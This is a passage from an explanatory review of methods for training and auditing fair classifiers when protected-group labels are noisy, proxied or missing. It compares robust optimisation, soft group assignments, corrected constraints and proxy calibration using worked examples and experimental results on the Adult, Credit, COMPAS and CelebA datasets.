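The idea comes from work on auditing. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2021; first circulated in 2019) considers an auditor with two datasets that cannot be joined person by person. One contains a lender's decisions and the applicants' surnames and postcodes, but not their race. The other, such as a census, links surnames and postcodes to race but not to lending decisions. Kallus and colleagues proved that even unlimited data of this kind generally cannot determine the disparity between groups, unless surnames and postcodes perfectly predict either race or the lending outcomes. They therefore calculated the full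 range of disparities that fit both datasets. In the example with 50% acceptance, that range runs from 40 points in favour of A to 40 points in favour of B.

Wang and colleagues used the same ranges for training. Let ŷ be the classifier's decision for a person, y the label and k the noisy group. The weight w(j | ŷ, y, k) is a candidate for the probability that such a person belongs to true group j. With two true groups and two noisy ones, there are 16 weights. Nobody knows their correct values, but they have to satisfy three conditions:

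- Σ w(j | ŷ, y, k) × P(ŷ, y | Ĝ = k) = P(G = j | Ĝ = k) for each j and k, where the sum runs over all values of ŷ and y
- Σ_j w(j | ŷ, y, k) = 1 for each ŷ, y and k
- no weight is negative

The last two conditions make the weights probabilities. The first, the law of total probability, ties the weights to what the auditor knows. If 80% of the people labelled A truly belong to A, the weights must average 80% across all the accepted and rejected people with that label. If equal numbers were accepted and rejected, for example, the weights could be 100% for the accepted people and 60% for the rejected ones.

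Given a set of weights, the constraint violation of true group j is:

J_j(θ, w) = E[h(θ, X, Y) × w(j | Ŷ, Y, Ĝ)] / P(G = j)

where Ŷ is the classifier's decision. The robust constraint requires this to be zero or less for every permitted w. For a fixed classifier, the violation and the conditions are all linear in w, so finding the worst case is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

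Kallus and colleagues also gave a formula for the extreme weights in the case of two groups and demographic parity. The largest possible share of true A members among the accepted people in noisy group k is the smaller of 1 and P(G = A | Ĝ = k) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Ĝ = k). The example gives:

| Accepted in each noisy group | Largest share of A among accepted, labelled A | Largest share of A among accepted, labelled B | Worst-case rate for true A, soft assignments | Worst-case rate for true A, DRO |
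|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 30% |

Only 200 people labelled B truly belong to A, so at 50% acceptance they can make up at most 40% of the 500 accepted people with that label. The two methods then agree. At 10% acceptance, soft assignments account for the fact that there are too few accepted people for DRO's worst case.

Both methods need some slack in their constraints. In this example, neither could guarantee exact demographic parity for a classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, because some permitted assignment always puts one group above the overall rate. Wang and colleagues include slack for true and false positive rates, and the same approach works here. With a slack of 5 percentage points, soft assignments would permit a classifier that accepts 5% of each noisy group, since the worst-case rate for a true group would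 be 10%. With the same slack, DRO would require any classifier that accepts anyone to accept at least 95% of people.

### Training with soft assignments

Training is harder with soft assignments than with DRO. The DRO ball stays fixed during training, but the permitted weights w depend on how many people in each noisy group the classifier accepts, so changing θ also changes the set of weights to guard against. As a result, the worst-case violation may not be convex in θ, even if the violation is convex for every fixed w, and gradient descent can end in a poor solution.

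Wang and colleagues first describe an ideal algorithm as a game between two players. In each round, one player chooses the θ that minimises the loss plus the penalties, whose sizes depend on the current multipliers λ_j. The other player then raises the multipliers for the constraints that fail. Finding the best θ requires an inner loop, in which the conditions that tie w to the classifier also become penalties. This loop relies on a *minimisation oracle*, a procedure assumed to find the lowest point of any function, however irregular. Such a procedure may not be practical for complicated functions.

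After T rounds the algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the values of θ from the game at random. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying the robust constraints by an amount that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), plus any error in the players' calculations. The expected constraint violation shrinks at the same rate. Halving this part of the error takes 16 times as many rounds. The rate is slow because raising R, the cap on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, tightens one bound and loosens the other. The bound on the violation shrinks as 1/R, while the bound on the excess loss grows as R/√T, and setting R to T^(1/4) balances them. The guarantee covers only the average over the classifiers in the mixture, so some of them may violate the constraints by more.

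For actual use, Wang and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear programme to find the worst weights w for the current classifier.
2. Hold these weights fixed and take one small step on θ to reduce the loss plus the penalties.
3. Update the prices according to the remaining violations.

The algorithm returns a single classifier, the one with the lowest loss among those that met the robust constraints on the training data. It is not guaranteed to find a good classifier, or any that meets the constraints. But any classifier that does meet them is fair to the true groups, apart from errors in the noise estimates and chance differences between the training data and new data.

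### What each method must know about the noise

The naive approach requires no information about the noise, while DRO requires a bound γ_j for each group. If γ_j is too low, the true group's distribution may lie outside the ball, in which case the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the classifier is less accurate because training accounts for distributions further from the noisy group's than the true one is.

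Soft assignments need the whole noise model, P(G = j | Ĝ = k) for every pair of groups, and the sizes of the true groups. A small auxiliary dataset with both kinds of label can supply these. The extra detail lets a practitioner model errors that run mostly in one direction, as when survey respondents favour a socially preferred answer, but it also makes the guarantee depend on more estimates. If the auxiliary data come from a different population, the probabilities may be wrong for the people being classified. Wang and colleagues left the effect of this mismatch to future work.

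With soft assignments, the noisy groups need not be estimates of the true ones. G could be the language people speak at home and Ĝ their country of residence, much like the pairing in the 2018 case study, provided someone knows how many speakers of each language live in each country. Wang and colleagues also sketched a version of DRO for groupings of different sizes but did not test it.

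## 2020 to 2026: how the robust methods performed and when proxies suffice

Wang and colleagues compared the naive approach, DRO and soft group assignments on two public datasets. They started with correct group labels and corrupted some of them, so they could check each classifier against the true groups.

On Adult, the groups were three race categories (white, black and other) and the goal was equal opportunity, which here meant that no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate. The other dataset, Credit, covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will default. The groups were three levels of education, and the goal was equalized odds with 3 percentage points of slack.

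Wang and colleagues created the noisy groups by picking a share γ of people at random and moving each to a randomly chosen one of the other two groups. They varied γ from 0.1 to 0.5. All the classifiers were linear and took the noisy group as an input. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data into training, validation and test sets.

### The price of robustness

With the true group labels, the fairness constraints barely affected the error rate. On Adult, it rose from 14.5% to 14.6%, while the worst-off group's shortfall in true positive rate shrank from about 7 percentage points to less than 1. On Credit, the error rate was 18.0% with or without constraints.

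The naive approach was about as accurate as training with the true labels, and it always met the constraints for the noisy groups. But its violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased.

DRO and soft assignments met the constraints for the true groups on average, but made more errors. The table gives their error rates on test data, in percent.

| | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft |
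|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| γ = 0.2 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| γ = 0.3 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| γ = 0.4 | 20.9 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| γ = 0.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Constraints on true labels | 14.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Negative for everyone | about 24 | about 24 | about 22 | about 22 |

The last row is a useful comparison because a classifier that gives everyone a negative decision meets every constraint. Its true and false positive rates are zero for every group, so there are no gaps. Its error rate is the share of positive labels. On Adult, the classifier trained with true group labels has an error rate about 9 points lower. At γ = 0.2, this advantage falls to about 8 points for soft assignments and 4 for DRO. At γ = 0.5, it is only about 2 points for both. On Credit, DRO loses more than half of the advantage even at γ = 0.1.

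Four of the 20 average violations were above zero, by 0.002 to 0.004, but all were within one standard error of it. Individual classifiers were less reliable. For soft assignments on Adult at γ = 0.3, the standard error over ten splits was 0.030, which implies a standard deviation of 9 or 10 percentage points across splits, so some of those classifiers must have missed the constraint by several points.

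The noise was also easier to handle than real labelling errors would be. The robust methods are designed for errors that may be linked to the classifier's decisions, but random flips create such a link only if the classifier uses the noisy label. Wang and colleagues also calculated the noise rates from the true labels, so the experiments do not show how the methods perform when a practitioner's estimates are wrong.

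Random flipping also changes the sizes of the groups, which violates the condition for Lemma 1. About 85% of the people in Adult are white. At γ = 0.2, a tenth of them receive the label "black", and they outnumber the black people who keep that label. The mislabelling rates that Wang and colleagues used for DRO were therefore not guaranteed to bound the TV distance, although DRO's average violations were still close to or below zero.

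### Correcting the constraints instead

In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticised the theoretical guarantee for soft assignments because it covers only the average of a randomised classifier. A mixture of one accurate but unfair classifier and one fair but inaccurate classifier might meet both targets on average even though neither meets both. They also objected to the ideal algorithm's reliance on a minimisation oracle and to the practical algorithm's lack of guarantees. Wang and colleagues had already conceded both points and added that a mixture of models can be difficult to use.

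Celis and colleagues proposed estimating the true groups' rates from the noisy ones and constraining those estimates. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each and that 20% of each carry the wrong label. The bank accepts 500 of the people labelled A and 410 of those labelled B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.82, which passes a rule that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one. If a and b are the numbers accepted from the true groups, then:

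- 0.8a + 0.2b = 500
- 0.2a + 0.8b = 410

The solution is a = 530 and b = 380. The true ratio is only 0.72, so the classifier breaks the rule. For any number of groups, the method puts the mislabelling probabilities in a matrix and inverts it. Each group's members must be labelled correctly more than half the time.

This correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions within each true group. It would fail in the earlier example, where the noisy rates were both 50% but the true rates were 70% and 30%, because the corrected rates would also be 50%. DRO and soft assignments allow for that case.

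Celis and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their method very probably yields a single classifier that is close to the best fair one. The proof requires the best fair classifier to accept a minimum share of people from every group, and the guarantee weakens as that minimum approaches zero. In their experiments on Adult, they set this minimum to zero, so their guarantee does not cover those experiments, just as the other team's guarantee does not cover all of its own.

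They compared the methods on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that is used to predict reoffending. In the tests with two groups, they mislabelled 30% of one group and 10% of the other, and gave every method the correct noise rates. They also tested post-processing on noisy groups, which Awasthi and co-authors had analysed in 2020. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the lowest group false positive rate divided by the highest, which is 1 when the rates are equal.

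| | No constraints | Post-processing | Soft assignments | Corrected constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80%, 0.45 | 77%, 0.89 | 70%, 0.76 | 77%, 0.91 |
| Adult, race | 80%, 0.81 | 80%, 0.90 | 76%, 0.92 | 77%, 0.88 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67%, 0.70 | 66%, 0.77 | 59%, 0.84 | 60%, 0.82 |
| COMPAS, race (3 groups) | 67%, 0.57 | not applicable | 56%, 0.85 | 53%, 0.93 |

The corrected constraints look clearly better than soft assignments only for sex on Adult, and even there the standard errors are large enough to leave doubt. For race on COMPAS, the corrected constraints were fairer than soft assignments but less accurate. Post-processing, the simplest method, did about as well as the corrected constraints on Adult. Most of the Adult results are also unimpressive, because a classifier that gave everyone a negative decision would be 76% accurate.

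A more serious problem is that Celis and colleagues measured fairness on the noisy groups in the test data, not the true ones, so we can't tell from the comparison which method protects the true groups better.

Narasimhan and co-authors, including some of the 2020 team, used a different method in a follow-up. Wang and colleagues describe it as generating many possible sets of true labels that fit the noise model and enforcing the fairness constraints on all of them at once. The method extends the idea behind soft assignments.

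### When fairness on a proxy carries over

The 2018 paper did not settle when a proxy group can replace a protected group. Much of the later work depends on conditional independence, meaning that within each true group, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Awasthi and co-authors rely on assumptions of this kind to prove that post-processing on noisy groups does no harm. Celis and colleagues point out that the proof also covers only two groups and assumes that the group labels are correct when the classifier is in use.

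A proxy can be highly accurate and still fail this condition. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. Two equally large groups, A and B, have one feature x between 0 and 1:

- In group A, 80% of people have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 20% from 0.75 to 1.
- In group B, 60% have values spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.75, and 40% from 0.75 to 1.

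The best guess is that anyone with x at or below 0.5 belongs to A and anyone above it belongs to B. This is right for 90% of people. To give both guessed groups the same distribution of scores, the method adds 0.3 to x for guessed members of A and subtracts 0.2 for guessed members of B. Both groups' scores are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8.

The true groups' scores still differ. In group A, 40% of members score between 0.3 and 0.55, compared with 60% in group B. A bank that approved everyone above 0.55 would therefore approve 60% of A and 40% of B, even though it would approve the guessed groups at equal rates. This happens because every misclassified member of A has a high score. In another example, Generali Lince and colleagues start with a scoring rule that is fair when it uses the true group. When they replace the true group with a guess, 25% of one group and 50% of the other score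 at least 0.625.

Estimating the probability that each person belongs to a group can work where a single best guess fails. In the first example, a third of the people with x above 0.75 belong to A. If the bank counts each of them as one-third A and two-thirds B, it recovers the true approval rates of 60% and 40%. Diana and co-authors (2022) developed this idea into *multiaccurate* proxies. Such a proxy gives each person a probability of belonging to a group, and for every permitted classifier, its errors average zero among the people that classifier would accept. The estimated number of group members among those people is then correct, even if the proxy is often wrong about individuals. Training the proxy requires data on the true groups, however, and those data must represent the people whom the bank will classify.

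In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to do without true group labels. They showed that, with two groups and conditional independence, the error in a gap measured by proxy grows with both the true gap and the proxy's error rate. Proxies are therefore least trustworthy when a classifier is very unfair. On COMPAS, with race guessed from last names, some classifiers appeared to have a demographic parity gap of 0.02 when the true gap was above 0.10.

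Their remedy uses three proxies and estimates the error rates from how often the proxies agree. For example, suppose two groups are equally large and each proxy is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of cases. If each were wrong 30% of the time, they would agree in only 37%. The method then uses the estimated error rates to correct the measured gap, much as Celis and colleagues correct their constraints. It requires the proxies' errors to be independent of each other within each true group, and each proxy to do better than chance. The errors can depend on the classifier's decisions, because the method can estimate separate error rates for accepted and rejected people.

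Zhu and colleagues tested this on seven COMPAS classifiers, with three name-based proxies that were right 69% of the time on average. When they used a proxy directly, their estimates of the demographic parity gap were off by 41% to 51% of its true size. Calibration reduced the error to between 11% and 31%. The best results came from using the same error rates for accepted and rejected people, which again assumes conditional independence. They suggest that the proxies may not have met the method's requirements within each subset, which is plausible because all three rely on names.

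Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. With proxies that were right only 58% of the time, the direct measurement was off by 78%, and the calibrated ones by 9% or 20%, depending on the version. With proxies that were right 82% of the time, the direct measurement was off by only 7%, while the version with shared error rates was off by 21%. These tests favoured the method, because they simulated two of the three proxies and added random noise that suited its assumptions.

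Calibration also helped in training. On CelebA, enforcing demographic parity with the uncorrected proxy left a gap of 0.058, compared with 0.021 with the true labels. Six calibrated versions left gaps between 0.015 and 0.045, and all were more accurate than the uncorrected one. Zhu and colleagues argue that weak proxies are preferable because they reveal less about any individual. Their results support using them to measure fairness, provided the errors are corrected.

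### Wrong labels can be worse than missing ones

A practitioner with doubtful labels can also discard them. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) compared wrong and missing labels in *FAIRSPLIT*. Their method divides a neural network's internal features into two parts, one that makes the prediction and one that collects information about the protected group. They trained it on CelebA to predict whether a face had been labelled attractive, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

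| Share of labels affected | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| 70% | not tested | 46.5 |

Without any fairness method, the gap was 52.8 points, so making 30% of the labels wrong removed the whole benefit, while deleting 30% preserved most of it. Wrong labels did more damage than the loss of information alone would suggest. Flipping 30% of two-group labels is equivalent to replacing 60% of them with coin tosses, which leaves 40% intact. Yet the gap was smaller with 70% of the labels missing, when only 30% were intact. Wrong labels probably make the network's features look less related to gender than they are, so the fairness penalty is too weak. The labels left after deletion don't cause this problem.

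This is one method on one dataset, and Shkabrii and colleagues did not retune it for noisy labels. The deleted labels were also a random sample, whereas doubtful labels may be concentrated in particular groups. Still, some methods already treat doubtful labels differently. FairDSR, described in the 2025 survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues, predicts missing group labels and applies fairness constraints only to people whose predicted labels are fairly certain.

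The survey shows that the basic problem with proxies persists. Several newer methods infer groups by clustering people or learning hidden variables, but cannot guarantee that the inferred groups match the real ones. Methods that start with some true labels can do better, but may work less well when most labels are missing. Other methods use no group labels and improve results for whoever the classifier serves worst. These methods can mistake outliers for a disadvantaged group, and they do not necessarily equalise rates between groups.

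### Who defines the groups

Even perfect labels would not settle which fairness goal to pursue or which groups to protect. Wang and colleagues stressed in their broader impact statement that their methods take both as given. They cited research showing that equalising acceptance rates can have undesirable long-term effects, and recommended that experts in the relevant field help choose the goal.

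The choice of groups is also contentious. Wang and colleagues noted that racial and gender categories have a long political and legal history and urged practitioners to ask who collected the labels and on what assumptions. Their experiment on Adult put everyone who was neither white nor black into one group called "other". A classifier could satisfy the constraint for that group while treating, say, Asian and Native American people very differently. Sometimes another attribute suits the purpose better. Wang, Yin and colleagues cite *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial analysis software that used skin type because racial categories vary over time and between places.

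Fairness for each group separately does not ensure fairness for their intersections. Suppose a bank approves 90% of black men and white women but only 10% of black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each gender, so constraints that require equal approval rates by race and by gender would be met despite the disparity.

Wang and colleagues also warned that group fairness may not be enough where background injustice is serious. Credit scoring, the subject of one of their experiments, can itself deepen inequality by sorting people into economic classes that affect their later opportunities. They advised practitioners to consider such effects before using any algorithm in a sensitive setting, even one that meets its fairness constraints.
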